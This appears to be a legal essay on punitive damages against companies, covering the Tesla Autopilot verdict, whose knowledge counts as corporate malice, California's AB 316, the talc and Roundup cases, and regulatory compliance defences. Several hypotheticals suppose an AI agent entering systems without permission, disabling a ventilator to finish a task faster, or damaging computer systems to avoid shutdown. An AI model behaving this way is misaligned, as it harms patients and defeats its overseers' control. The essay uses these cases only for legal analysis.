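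As a fallback, Tesla asked for a smaller award. Florida ordinarily limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages "awarded". Tesla calculated the limit from its $42.57 million share of the compensatory damages, which gives $127.71 million. If the full $129 million in compensatory damages counts, the limit is $387 million and the jury's punitive award is lawful under the statute. Tesla also argued that due process allowed no more than $42.57 million in punitive damages, a one-to-one ratio.

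Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reported that she found the trial evidence "more than supported" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments for setting it aside. Her position on punitive liability therefore still depended largely on her June 2025 reasons. Those reasons answer Tesla's reliance on *Banner* well, since she had already considered that case. They are less satisfying on the evidence that Tesla says she later excluded, because the safety board's warning and Tesla's public statements were central to them.

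### The appeal

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and its supporters filed several briefs in July 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stressed that the jury had found the driver primarily responsible. A defendant can be a smaller cause of an accident and still have consciously disregarded the danger, so that finding does not rule out punitive damages, but it does make the size of the award harder to defend. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive award to three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

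The plaintiffs responded in September that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had misled McGee about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). This supports liability for compensatory damages, but it supports the punitive award less if Tesla is right that Bloom had ruled out the marketing as a reason to punish. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers also disputed the claim that such awards discourage innovation, arguing that they encourage companies to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

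*Banner* remains Tesla's best precedent, because federal judges applying Florida law generally follow the state's appeals courts unless there is good reason to think the Florida Supreme Court would disagree. *Perlmutter* may give the plaintiffs such a reason. That June 2026 decision required judges to consider only the claimant's evidence when deciding whether she may plead punitive damages, whereas the Fourth District in *Banner* had relied on evidence that Tesla followed industry practice and warned its drivers. But *Perlmutter* did not change what a plaintiff must prove at trial, so Tesla can still cite *Banner* on how serious the misconduct must be.

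In November 2026, Tesla again urged the Eleventh Circuit to vacate the verdict. It blamed McGee's recklessness for the crash and denied that any defect in the car had caused it (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

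## Whose knowledge counts: punishing a company

A large company being sued often has a record of the danger that perhaps nobody senior read, as with Tesla's strikeout logs. Conscious disregard is a state of mind, which a company can have only through the people who work for it. Each state therefore needs a rule about whose knowledge and choices can justify punishing the company.

### The two main rules

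An employer must pay compensatory damages for torts that its employees, even junior ones, commit in the course of their jobs. Some states extend this rule to punitive damages. Alabama's courts did so in *Pacific Mutual Life Insurance Co. v. Haslip* (1991), where an insurance agent had pocketed premiums and left his customers without health insurance. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the extension was constitutional, reasoning that it gives companies a strong incentive to watch their agents.

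Other states punish an employer only if its managers or leaders shared in the wrong. Many of them draw on section 909 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which allows punitive damages if the employer authorised the act, ratified it afterwards, or recklessly employed an unfit person. It also allows them if the wrongdoer worked "in a managerial capacity" and was acting within the scope of the job. The California Supreme Court's *White v. Ultramar, Inc.* (1999) quotes the section's official explanation that punishing a personally innocent employer is ordinarily improper, but that punishment for a manager's outrageous act discourages companies from giving important positions to unfit people.

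"Managerial capacity" is the least precise of these terms, and the Restatement doesn't define it. In *Exxon*, the trial judge used a similar rule to attribute a tanker captain's recklessness to the company. But in *Nittinger v. Holman* (2003), the Nevada Supreme Court refused to punish a company for a battery and false imprisonment by its security officers, who were lower-ranking staff.

### California's four routes

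California's § 3294(b), added in 1980, gives a plaintiff four ways to make a company pay punitive damages for an employee's misconduct. Each depends on what an officer, director or managing agent knew or did.

A plaintiff can seek punitive damages from a company by proving that one of its leaders knew an employee was unfit and employed him in conscious disregard of other people's safety. For example, a haulage company might owe punitive damages if its operations director hired a driver knowing he had repeated convictions for drunk driving. The legislature replaced the Restatement's "reckless" with "conscious disregard", so the company would not be liable for punitive damages on this basis if the director had merely failed to check the driver's record.

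The plaintiff can also prove that a leader authorised the misconduct, knowingly ratified it afterwards, or was personally guilty of malice, oppression or fraud. The last option suits most product cases, where the alleged wrong is a decision by senior staff to sell something dangerous.

### Who sets corporate policy

Officers and directors are easy to identify, so most disputes are about who counts as a managing agent. In *White*, an assistant manager at a convenience store testified at a former colleague's unemployment hearing. Lorraine Salla, the zone manager, fired the assistant manager the same day, supposedly for taking a soda without paying. The jury awarded $300,000 in punitive damages.

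The California Supreme Court held that a managing agent must exercise "substantial discretionary authority over decisions that ultimately determine corporate policy." The power to hire and fire is not enough. Supervisors commit the wrong in most employment cases, so a rule based on that power would have exposed employers to punitive damages in nearly all of them. Salla qualified because she ran eight stores with at least 65 employees, and her superiors left most decisions about the stores to her.

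In the California Court of Appeal's *Cruz v. HomeBase* (2000), a store's security staff accused Victor Cruz of stealing a sheet of plywood, although he had a receipt. Cruz said they handcuffed and kicked him. Their supervisor, John Kinsel, managed a few security employees in a single store. The court defined corporate policy as the general principles that guide a company, or rules it intends its staff to follow consistently over time. Kinsel had no say in corporate policy, so the court threw out $400,000 in punitive damages. The Santa Barbara Superior Court was still applying this definition in a case filed in 2025. Proskauer's *CRST, Inc. v. Superior Court* (2017) reports that the same reasoning protected a trucking company that year, because its fleet manager had no authority to set or change policy.

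In *Roby v. McKesson* (2009), the California Supreme Court appeared to narrow the test. It explained that "corporate policy" in *White* meant "formal policies that affect a substantial portion of the company" and are likely to come to its leaders' attention. The supervisor who had harassed Charlene Roby, an employee, over a medical condition oversaw four people in a company of more than 20,000 and did not meet the test.

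McKesson still owed punitive damages, because Roby had once told two midlevel managers that the harassment was about her condition, and the company did nothing. McKesson did not dispute that at least one of them was a managing agent. The court treated the inaction as enough for liability but thought the evidence was weak. It cut the punitive award from $15 million to $1,905,000.

Cruz also argued that the company ratified the misconduct, because the security staff sent reports of the incident to their superiors. This argument failed because ratification requires a leader to actually know of the misconduct and its malicious character, and nobody had shown that any leader learned this from the reports. A clear complaint to such a leader can therefore help a plaintiff more than a file of reports that might have prompted an investigation.

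In the California Court of Appeal's *Mazik v. GEICO General Insurance Company* (2019), the involvement of a regional administrator, Lon Grothen, was enough to expose GEICO to punitive damages. Michael Mazik had shattered his heel in a head-on collision and asked GEICO for $50,000 under his own policy. GEICO first offered $1,000, and he waited years for the full sum. Insurers had hoped that the stricter test would protect them, and Appellate Strategist's *California cutting back on punitive damages against insurers* (2010) had predicted that they would face punitive damages less often.

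Grothen approved settlements for more than 100 claims adjusters and said that keeping their valuations consistent was an extremely important part of his job. The court upheld $1 million in punitive damages. GEICO argued that *Roby* required control over formal policies, but it had never asked the trial judge to give the jury that definition, so the court did not have to decide the point. In a footnote, the court doubted that *Roby* excluded someone who controls how a company applies its written policies. That reading is sensible because written policies have little effect until someone decides how strictly staff must follow them.

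### Texas and Florida

Texas attributes gross negligence to a company through a vice-principal, a term that covers more people than California's managing agent. Vice-principals include corporate officers, people who manage a department or division, people with authority to hire, direct and fire employees, and people who perform duties that the law does not let an employer delegate. A supervisor whose power to hire and fire would not be enough under California's *White* decision may therefore qualify in Texas.

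The Texas Supreme Court also held in *Ellender* that jurors may infer a company's gross negligence from everything it did and failed to do. Mobil's practice of protecting its own employees but not contract workers looks like a company decision even if nobody can identify who made it.

In Florida, § 768.72(3) first requires that the employee's own conduct meet the state's standard for punitive damages. The plaintiff must then prove that the employer actively and knowingly took part in that conduct; that its officers, directors or managers knowingly condoned, ratified or consented to it; or that the employer's own gross negligence contributed to the injury. The statute does not expressly require "managers" to have authority over policy, which should help plaintiffs. Plaintiffs can prove gross negligence without showing that leaders knew about the particular act, although Florida courts have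 generally looked for a managing agent responsible for the company's own negligence.

### Adding together what different employees know

Suppose a developer sells a hospital an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. A tester at the company has seen the agent enter computer systems without permission. A salesman knows that the hospital will connect it to life-support equipment. The vice-president who approves the sale knows neither fact. Anyone who knew both would see the danger, but nobody knows both. If a patient is hurt, the question is whether a jury may combine what the employees knew and punish the company for consciously disregarding the danger.

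In other fields, federal courts have disagreed about whether a company's knowledge includes everything its employees know between them. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the judge told jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew, and the First Circuit upheld the bank's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals. It reasoned that companies should not escape responsibility by dividing information among their staff. But in *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a civil suit over false claims for government money, the D.C. Circuit refused to let jurors find a guilty mind by combining innocent facts known to different people who might never have spoken to each other.

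California plaintiffs have relied on *Romo v. Ford Motor Co.* (2002), a case about a dangerous vehicle. Tyson & Mendes' *$15 million punitive damages award vacated in asbestos injury case* says that in *Romo* the company's acts as a whole proved a policy of conscious disregard. On that reading, a plaintiff need not identify any guilty leader. Another court later vacated *Romo* on other grounds.

A California appeal court rejected that reading in *Morgan v. J-M Manufacturing* (2021), a case about asbestos in pipes. At trial, the plaintiff had referred to the company as "they" without naming employees who acted with malice, according to the National Law Review's *California Appellate Court Vacates $15 Million Punitive Damages Award*. Horvitz & Levy explain that, under *Morgan*, a plaintiff may prove what information a company had and how its managers made decisions, then ask the jury to infer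 that the information reached the people who set policy, but may not ask it to speculate. Severson & Werson add that the plaintiffs in *Romo* had such evidence about Ford's management.

This is easier than producing a memo addressed to the chief executive, but it isn't aggregation, because the jury in *Romo* could infer that somebody senior knew enough to be guilty, while in the hospital example nobody did. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3947. Punitive Damages* lets jurors punish malice by "one or more" leaders, so a plaintiff could argue that they may combine two directors' knowledge. But the instruction still requires malice, and it is hard to see how two directors who each missed the danger could have consciously disregarded it together.

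Opponents of aggregation have the better argument where the remedy is punishment, although supporters are right that rejecting it favors large companies. Justice Mosk, concurring in *White*, warned that a rule confined to top policymakers would let companies with many layers of management escape punitive damages almost every time. At a developer with ten employees, the tester and the vice-president would probably have talked to each other. Still, failing to connect the facts may be negligent, and the injured patient can recover compensation for that. If leaders deliberately kept the facts apart, that is much worse, but the plaintiff can then accuse those leaders directly.

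### Harm done by an AI agent

Now suppose the vice-president had received the tester's report and approved the sale anyway. The AI agent, without being told to, disables a ventilator while looking for a faster way to finish a task.

An AI agent is not an employee and, in law, has no malice for a court to attribute to the developer. Even in states that punish employers for any employee's act, the plaintiff therefore needs a culpable human, though a junior engineer might be enough. In California, she needs an officer, director or managing agent who approved the system's training, testing or release while aware of the danger.

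The unfit-employee route resembles this case, because the vice-president put something to work knowing that it had a dangerous tendency. Section 3294(b) refers to employees, but the plaintiff doesn't need to argue that the system is one, because the vice-president's decision to sell it can itself be malice. If executives leave the system running unchanged after the first accident, later victims can use that decision in the same way. It helps the first victim less, because it came after her injury and a company cannot ratify an employee's malice if no employee acted maliciously.

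Job titles will matter less than control over release. An executive who writes the company's release criteria sets the sort of formal policy that *Roby* described, but a tester who only reports results, even alarming ones, does not. The hardest case is a middle manager who waives a failed test. Mosk cited *Siva v. General Tire* (1983), in which a plant manager knew how badly a tire was damaged but did not follow the company's written repair standards. In Mosk's view, the manager had created an "implicit local policy" of ignoring them. The majority in *White* instead cited *Siva* as a case where managers had no discretion to depart from those standards, so a developer would argue that a manager who broke company rules was not making policy.

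A company that hires outsiders can still owe punitive damages. The insurer in *Major v. Western Home* had engaged another firm to process the homeowners' claim and still had to pay them, according to Horvitz & Levy's *California Court of Appeal Affirms $646,000 Punitive Damages Award* (2009). An outside laboratory that only tests a model has less authority than a firm handling claims. But if the laboratory sends its findings to the executive who approves the release, those findings become evidence of what the executive knew.

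### What AB 316 changes

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from defending itself by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law, AB 316, took effect on January 1, 2026. Defendants can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had feared that courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) explains that late amendments to the bill clarified which defences and evidence remained available. The committee's analyst knew of no defendant who had won by blaming an autonomous system. The analysis cites one attempt, by Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after his trip. The airline argued that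 the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay the passenger $812.02.

The law helps plaintiffs, but it does not establish malice. Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* accurately calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", because it removes an excuse but the plaintiff must still prove her claim. The California Senate Rules Committee discussed it in terms of negligence and due care, and a company can be careless without any of its leaders consciously disregarding a danger. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) likewise presented her bill as a guardrail for responsible use.

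Some plaintiffs read the law more broadly. In May 2026 the parents of Sam Nelson, who died at 19 after mixing drugs and alcohol, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026) quotes their complaint, which cites the law and asserts that a developer is liable for proven harm no matter how "clever, independent, willful, spiteful" its product may be. This goes too far even for compensatory damages, because the developer can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that others were at fault. To win punitive damages from the company, the parents would also have to prove what Altman or another leader knew.

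A developer accused of malice can still argue that none of its managers foresaw what the agent would do, because this defense concerns the managers' state of mind and does not shift responsibility to the software. The defense fails if the managers knew that the agent often behaved unpredictably and gave it access to dangerous equipment anyway.

### Sign-off records and the incentive not to know

Approval records can show what a company's leader knew. GEICO argued that Grothen had relied on his adjusters' misleading summaries and had not reviewed Mazik's medical records himself. But the California Court of Appeal pointed to seven entries in an electronic claims diary in which he had given approval or instructions. He also had access to the full file and spot-checked his adjusters' work, and even the summaries mentioned a "grossly comminuted fracture", meaning a bone broken into many pieces.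 The jury could conclude from this evidence that he knew how serious the injury was. A developer's release log, with the test results attached, could prove what an executive knew in the same way.

A manager's approval of a decision proves much less if the manager did not know the facts behind it. In *Bryant v. SDG&E*, an unpublished 2015 opinion, a managing agent had made the final decision to fire an employee. The appeal court vacated $1.3 million in punitive damages because there was no evidence that this manager knew his subordinates had acted maliciously in recommending the firing. On appeal the employee blamed three more managers, but the court would not consider them because he had not presented them to the jury as managing agents. Horvitz & Levy's *Punitive damages vacated because senior management did not approve misconduct* (2015) treats that refusal as an ordinary rule of appeals.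 Someone suing an AI developer should therefore present to the jury, as managing agents, all the leaders who may have known of the danger.

Safety committees make this easier if their minutes record who attended and what they heard. Members who can block a release may be managing agents, while those who only advise probably aren't, but their minutes can show what they told the person who decided. An escalation rule, which requires staff to report serious test failures to a named executive, also supports the kind of inference that *Morgan* allows. A jury that sees the rule and the failed test can reasonably infer that the report reached the executive, unless the company shows that someone broke the rule.

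This gives companies a perverse incentive to keep bad news from executives. A developer is harder to punish if its executives receive only reassuring summaries, because staff reports of serious failures create evidence against them.

The law usually deals with deliberate ignorance through the doctrine of willful blindness. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the U.S. Supreme Court treated a defendant as knowing a fact if the defendant believed it was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An executive who suspects that a system has failed its tests and orders staff not to send the results would fit that description.

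California courts have not clearly treated willful blindness as knowledge for punitive damages. In *Cruz*, the California Court of Appeal required actual knowledge for ratification. But it also noted that there was no evidence that Kinsel's superiors had "deliberately or systematically avoided investigating" incidents to protect the company, which suggests that such evidence could matter. In a separate opinion in *Roby*, Justice Werdegar thought the record could show "a pattern of willful blindness" by McKesson's managers, and that this would make them considerably more culpable. She was discussing the size of the award, not whether the company could be liable.

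A plaintiff may not need the doctrine if she can prove that leaders designed the reporting system to keep bad news from reaching them. Whoever made such a company-wide rule is probably a managing agent, and a jury could find that making it was itself a conscious disregard of safety. She will have more trouble with an executive who was merely busy, or whose staff hid the failures on their own initiative.

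Executives also have a reason to want failed tests on record. If they respond to a failed test by delaying the release and fixing the fault, the log will prove that they knew of the danger, but it will also be their best evidence that they did not disregard it.

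## When scientific uncertainty defeats a claim

A company cannot consciously disregard a danger that its managers honestly doubted. Defendants therefore often answer punitive damages claims by arguing that scientists had not settled whether the product was harmful, or that the company met the "state of the art", the best knowledge and technology of the time. California appeal courts accepted this kind of defence for talcum powder in 2019 but rejected it for the weedkiller Roundup in 2020 and 2021.

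### How the defence changes with the claim

Unsettled science helps a defendant much more against a punitive claim than against a claim for compensation. In *Pilliod Order Denying Monsanto's Motion* (2019), a California trial judge wrote that, to prove failure to warn, two Roundup users had to show that the risk was "known or knowable" from the best scientific knowledge when the company sold the product. A company that never looked for a discoverable danger can lose under that test, even if its managers did not know about it.

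| Claim in California | What the company must have known | Effect of unsettled science |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent failure to warn | What a reasonable company would have known | May excuse silence, unless the early evidence already called for a warning |
| Strict liability for failure to warn | A risk that was known or knowable at the time | A defence if the best science could not have revealed the risk |
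| Design defect, judged by what consumers expect | Nothing | Relevant only to whether the product caused the injury |
| Punitive damages | The probable danger itself | A defence if managers honestly doubted the danger, even if they were careless to doubt it |

A plaintiff making any of these claims must also prove causation, so weak science can defeat the whole case before anyone considers punishment.

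### Talc: the company doubted what outside experts doubted

Eva Echeverria had used Johnson's Baby Powder on her genital area for about 42 years when doctors diagnosed her with ovarian cancer in 2007. A Los Angeles jury found that Johnson & Johnson and the subsidiary that made the powder had negligently failed to warn her. It awarded $70 million in compensation and $347 million in punitive damages, with all but $9 million of the total against the parent company. The trial judge threw out the verdict.

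In *Echeverria v. Johnson & Johnson* (2019), the California Court of Appeal held that the parent company was not liable because it had stopped making the talcum powder in 1967, before anyone had studied a link between talc and ovarian cancer. The court concluded that a jury could reasonably find the subsidiary negligent, although it let the trial judge's order for a new trial stand. But it rejected the $7 million in punitive damages against the subsidiary because the evidence could not prove malice.

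The company's files contained much that a plaintiff's lawyer could use. In 1997 an outside consultant told the subsidiary that at least nine published studies had found a statistically significant association between talc and ovarian cancer. He warned that if the talc industry denied this, the public might come to see it like the cigarette industry. Emails from 2005 and 2006 discussed a project to "defend talc" and expressed a wish for "helpful" scientists to take part in official evaluations. The court accepted that jurors could infer that the company was interested only in avoiding a finding that talc caused cancer.

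The company won on this point because outside experts had similar doubts. In 2006, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, had classified genital talc use as only "possibly" carcinogenic. Echeverria's own epidemiologist, Jack Siemiatycki, had chaired the IARC group and did not then think the evidence established a causal link. He changed his mind largely because of a study published in 2013, six years after her diagnosis. Before the lawsuit, her oncologist had never advised patients against using talc. No evidence showed that the company knew anything about the danger that outside scientists did not.

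The court concluded that a company that refuses to accept a causal link before experts do may be unreasonable and negligent, but its conduct is not despicable. It contrasted the case with *Pfeifer v. John Crane*, where the product was widely accepted as carcinogenic at the relevant time. It also refused to treat research published after Echeverria fell ill as proof that the company had acted with malice before then.

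Uncertainty about whether a safety measure works can also defeat a claim. The California Court of Appeal cited *Satcher v. Honda Motor Co.* (1995), in which a federal appeals court rejected punitive damages because experts genuinely disagreed about whether a proposed measure would help. No independent organisation required the measure, and the industry had rejected it. An AI developer could make the same argument about a safeguard that some researchers recommend and others think useless.

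Defendants may have to wait for a judge to accept such arguments. LexBlog's *The Not So Thin Line Between Negligence and Punitive Damages* (2022) observes that defence lawyers rarely feel confident that jurors will find negligence and stop there. It discusses another talc case in which jurors wanted to punish the defendant, a supplier, but the California Court of Appeal reversed the $3 million in punitive damages. Haight Brown & Bonesteel's *California Court of Appeal Reverses $3,000,000 Punitive Damages Award* (2022) reports that the plaintiff had developed mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, after years of using Old Spice powder, but had not proved malice, oppression or fraud.

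### Roundup: the company avoided the answer

Monsanto, which makes Roundup, seemed to have a better uncertainty defence than the talc company. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had allowed the sale of weedkillers containing glyphosate, Roundup's main ingredient, since 1974. In 1991 the agency found evidence that glyphosate did not cause cancer in humans, and in 2016 it called glyphosate "not likely to be carcinogenic" at relevant doses. Many foreign regulators agreed, but IARC had classified glyphosate as "probably" carcinogenic in 2015.

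Scientific uncertainty did not defeat the claim in *Johnson v. Monsanto* (2020). A jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages to Dewayne Johnson, who had developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer, after using Roundup. The trial judge cut this to about $39 million. The appeal court cut it further, to about $10 million, but held that the evidence supported punitive damages.

Alberta and Alva Pilliod, a married couple, developed the same disease. They had sprayed about a gallon of Roundup a week at their main home, nine months a year, from 1982 to 2011. A jury awarded each $1 billion in punitive damages. Judge Winifred Smith reduced their compensation and cut the punitive awards to four times the reduced amounts, about $45 million for Alberta and $25 million for Alva. The California Court of Appeal upheld the reduced awards in *Pilliod v. Monsanto Company* (2021).

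The court relied on how Monsanto had handled the question of cancer. The EPA had originally approved glyphosate based on studies that turned out to be invalid, and there was evidence that Monsanto knew this when the Pilliods began spraying. Monsanto eventually repeated the studies, and in 1983 the first valid mouse study found an increase in kidney tumours. Monsanto hired a pathologist to "persuade the agency" that glyphosate had not caused them. The EPA disagreed with him, and its scientists worked with Monsanto's to design a more powerful study, which Monsanto never carried out.

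In the late 1990s Monsanto asked James Parry, an expert on DNA damage, to review four worrying studies. He reported that glyphosate could cause such damage and recommended further research, but Monsanto did only part of it. William Heydens, who worked on product safety strategy, wrote to colleagues, "We simply aren't going to do the studies Parry suggests." He proposed finding another expert who would be more comfortable with the product and could influence regulators. Monsanto did not give Parry's reports to the EPA. It claimed that Parry later agreed at a meeting that glyphosate did not damage DNA, but it had no written statement from him.

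A senior Monsanto toxicologist, Donna Farmer, wrote in 2003 that the company could not say Roundup was not a carcinogen, because it had not done the necessary tests on the full product. The surfactant Monsanto added to help the weedkiller penetrate plants also helped it penetrate skin. The company never ran a long-term animal cancer study on any glyphosate product it sold in the United States. There was also evidence that its scientists had written parts of articles that outside experts would "just edit & sign".

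Justice Richman, dissenting in part, agreed that Monsanto could owe punitive damages but thought its conduct much less blameworthy than the majority did. He would have limited the punitive damages to the amount of compensatory damages. He saw a "genuine dispute" about whether Roundup caused cancer, and no evidence that Monsanto believed it did. One of the Pilliods' experts admitted that he had not thought glyphosate carcinogenic before 2015. Another conceded that reasonable people could still disagree about whether it was at the time of trial.

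A new plaintiff might be unable to bring the Pilliods' warning claim. According to *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* (Hjelmaas, 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held 7–2 in June 2026 that federal pesticide law bars such claims when the EPA has approved a label without a cancer warning. California courts had held the opposite (Morgan Lewis, *US Supreme Court Holds FIFRA Preempts State Law Failure to Warn Claims*, 2026). The Supreme Court's decision is about labels, so the Roundup opinions remain a useful guide to what counts as conscious disregard.

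### Where honest disagreement ends

The California Court of Appeal gave two main reasons in *Pilliod* for not following the talc case. First, Monsanto had sold a product while knowing that the studies behind its approval were invalid, and had acted to impede or distort research. Second, IARC had classified glyphosate as a "probable" carcinogen, a category that covers 8 percent of the substances it reviews. Talc was classified as a "possible" carcinogen, a category that covers about 31 percent.

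The difference in classification is a less convincing way to distinguish the cases. IARC reached its conclusion about glyphosate in 2015, after most of the Pilliods' spraying, and the talc court had refused to use later science to prove earlier malice. The *Pilliod* court pointed out that some of the data IARC relied on had been available to Monsanto since 1980. But that shows mainly that Monsanto should have recognised the danger, which is closer to negligence than to malice. The distinction therefore rests mostly on the evidence about Monsanto's conduct.

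Honest disagreement about the science generally protects a company from punitive damages, but avoiding or suppressing the answer does not. The talc company argued about studies that anyone could read, whereas Monsanto declined to run studies that might have gone against it and kept an unfavourable report from its regulator.

Refusing a test is only circumstantial evidence that managers knew what it would show, and the strength of that evidence depends on why they refused. If a test costs $50,000 and the product earns $1 billion a year, the expense is not a believable reason for skipping it, so jurors may infer that managers feared the result. Refusing a test that would cost $50 million and probably settle nothing proves very little.

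The line between arguing and suppressing is also unclear. The talc company wanted "helpful" scientists involved, and its staff discussed promoting studies that would support its position. The court excused this partly because no evidence showed that it had affected IARC's conclusion. That is a weak basis for a defence, since a company's state of mind is the same whether or not its lobbying succeeds.

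### A developer that studies the danger and proceeds

Suppose an AI developer spends $200 million a year on safety research. Its researchers test whether a new AI agent will damage computer systems to avoid being shut down.

If careful tests find no such behaviour and the agent later damages a hospital's records, the developer has a strong defence because it looked for the danger and reasonably believed the agent was safe. If the tests find the behaviour in 3 percent of trials and managers release the agent unchanged, the research becomes the hospital's best evidence. The $200 million shows that the company took the subject seriously, which makes it harder for managers to claim they did not understand the result.

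Ambiguous results are the difficult case. Suppose the researchers see the behaviour twice, cannot reproduce it, and ask for another month of testing, but managers refuse because a competitor is about to launch. This resembles Monsanto's treatment of Parry, whose review hurt the company because it had commissioned the work and then rejected much of his advice. The developer could improve its position by keeping the agent away from critical systems until the researchers had finished. If it took no such precaution, a jury could reasonably conclude that the managers preferred not to know.

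AI developers also have more private information than the talc company did. Outside scientists could read the talc studies, but they often cannot examine an unreleased AI system or see its test results. A developer that says experts are divided will have to say whether those experts had seen the same information as its own staff.

### What experts disagree about in AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes wide disagreement about whether people could lose control of advanced AI. Some experts consider a loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the harm would be so severe.

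Surveys give a rough idea of how widely expert estimates vary. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. One question concerned the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. The median was 10 percent when the question specified that the outcome resulted from humans' inability to control advanced AI, although this narrower scenario should be no more likely than the broader one. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

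In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. The median "superforecaster", someone with an exceptional record of accurate predictions on other subjects, put it at 0.38 percent.

### Unknown risk or known chance?

A developer's best argument is that these numbers reflect how little the respondents know about the risk. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so no one can check the estimates as epidemiologists check a cancer rate. The answers change with the wording of the question, and they concern AI in general over many decades, not the system that injured the plaintiff. The talc company did not have to accept a danger before the experts did, even with dozens of published studies available to it, so it would be odd to punish a developer for failing to accept a risk when the evidence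 for it is an opinion poll.

The plaintiff can reply that the talc experts disagreed about whether the product was dangerous at all, whereas many AI experts disagree only about how dangerous AI is. An expert who puts the chance of disaster at 3 percent and one who puts it at 20 percent are far apart, but both think the chance is serious. Suppose half of a bridge's inspectors put the chance of collapse this year at 10 percent and the other half at zero. An owner with no reason to trust one group over the other should not act as though the chance were zero, and if he opens the bridge without further checks, he knowingly risks other people's lives.

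The reply correctly describes how a careful person should treat uncertainty, but it goes too far as a legal argument. The talc company's managers also knew of a credible possibility that a product used by huge numbers of women caused cancer. If that awareness were enough, Echeverria should have kept her punitive award. A plaintiff who relies on the surveys alone would therefore probably lose in California, especially since it is unresolved whether a small chance of disaster is "probable". The same plaintiff would have a better argument in Texas, where the jury must consider the magnitude of the potential harm, but she would still have to prove what the company's managers actually believed.

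Expert warnings are more useful for proving notice. In *Pilliod*, the parties agreed to tell jurors that 153 people had sued Monsanto over Roundup by November 2016. The jurors could treat those suits as evidence that Monsanto had notice of the cancer claims before Alva Pilliod stopped spraying, whether or not the suits were well founded. A judge might admit a survey of AI researchers on the same basis, if the developer's leaders had read it and it concerned the kind of failure that hurt the plaintiff. The plaintiff would then need evidence about the particular system, such as a failed test or a study the developer refused to do.

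## When following regulations bars punishment

A company accused of knowingly endangering people often answers that it did everything the government required. Under the ordinary judge-made rule, compliance is evidence of good faith but does not bar punitive damages. Jurors may decide that managers who followed the rules thought their product was safe, or that the managers knew the rules left people in danger. Monsanto owed punitive damages over Roundup even though U.S. regulators had long allowed its sale. Several legislatures have replaced the judge-made rule with statutes that forbid punitive damages if the company complied with regulations.

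### Compliance as evidence

Even where compliance is only evidence against punitive damages, a judge who keeps it from the jury risks a new trial. In *Hrymoc v. Ethicon Inc* (2021), patients in New Jersey won verdicts against the makers of pelvic mesh, a surgical implant. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the mesh through its 510(k) process, which admits devices substantially similar to ones already on the market without the fuller premarket approval review. The trial court excluded all evidence of the clearance, although the patients had stressed how little the makers tested the mesh. The appeal court vacated the verdicts, partly because the clearance was relevant to whether the makers had shown wanton and willful disregard for safety.

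Evidence that a company followed regulations is most persuasive when the regulator knew about the danger that hurt the plaintiff and judged it acceptable. It is much less persuasive if the company knew something the regulator did not.

### Approval of drugs and devices

New Jersey's *Section 2A:58C-5* (2022) bars punitive damages if the harmful product was a drug, medical device, food or food additive that the FDA had approved or licensed before sale. The bar also covers products generally recognised as safe and effective under conditions set by the FDA. It does not apply if the manufacturer "knowingly withheld or misrepresented" information that FDA rules required it to submit and that was material and relevant to the plaintiff's injury.

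According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), the mesh makers could not use this bar because 510(k) clearance is not approval. The difference dates from the FDA's early powers. As *Hrymoc v. Ethicon Inc* (2023) explains, a 1938 statute required approval of new drugs, but the agency did not gain control over medical devices until 1976.

Three other states have similar rules for drugs, with different exceptions:

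- **Ohio.** Ohio's *Section 2307.80* protects manufacturers of drugs and devices made and labelled as the FDA approved, and of over-the-counter drugs that meet federal conditions. The plaintiff can defeat the bar by proving, by a preponderance of the evidence, that the manufacturer fraudulently withheld relevant information from the FDA or misrepresented it.
- **Utah.** Utah's § 78B-8-203 covers only drugs, and the plaintiff must prove knowing concealment or misrepresentation by clear and convincing evidence.
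- **Oregon.** Oregon's *§ 30.927* (2023) also covers only drugs, but its exception extends to information that the manufacturer hid from the prescribing doctor. A manufacturer that intentionally fails to carry out a valid recall order can still owe punitive damages.

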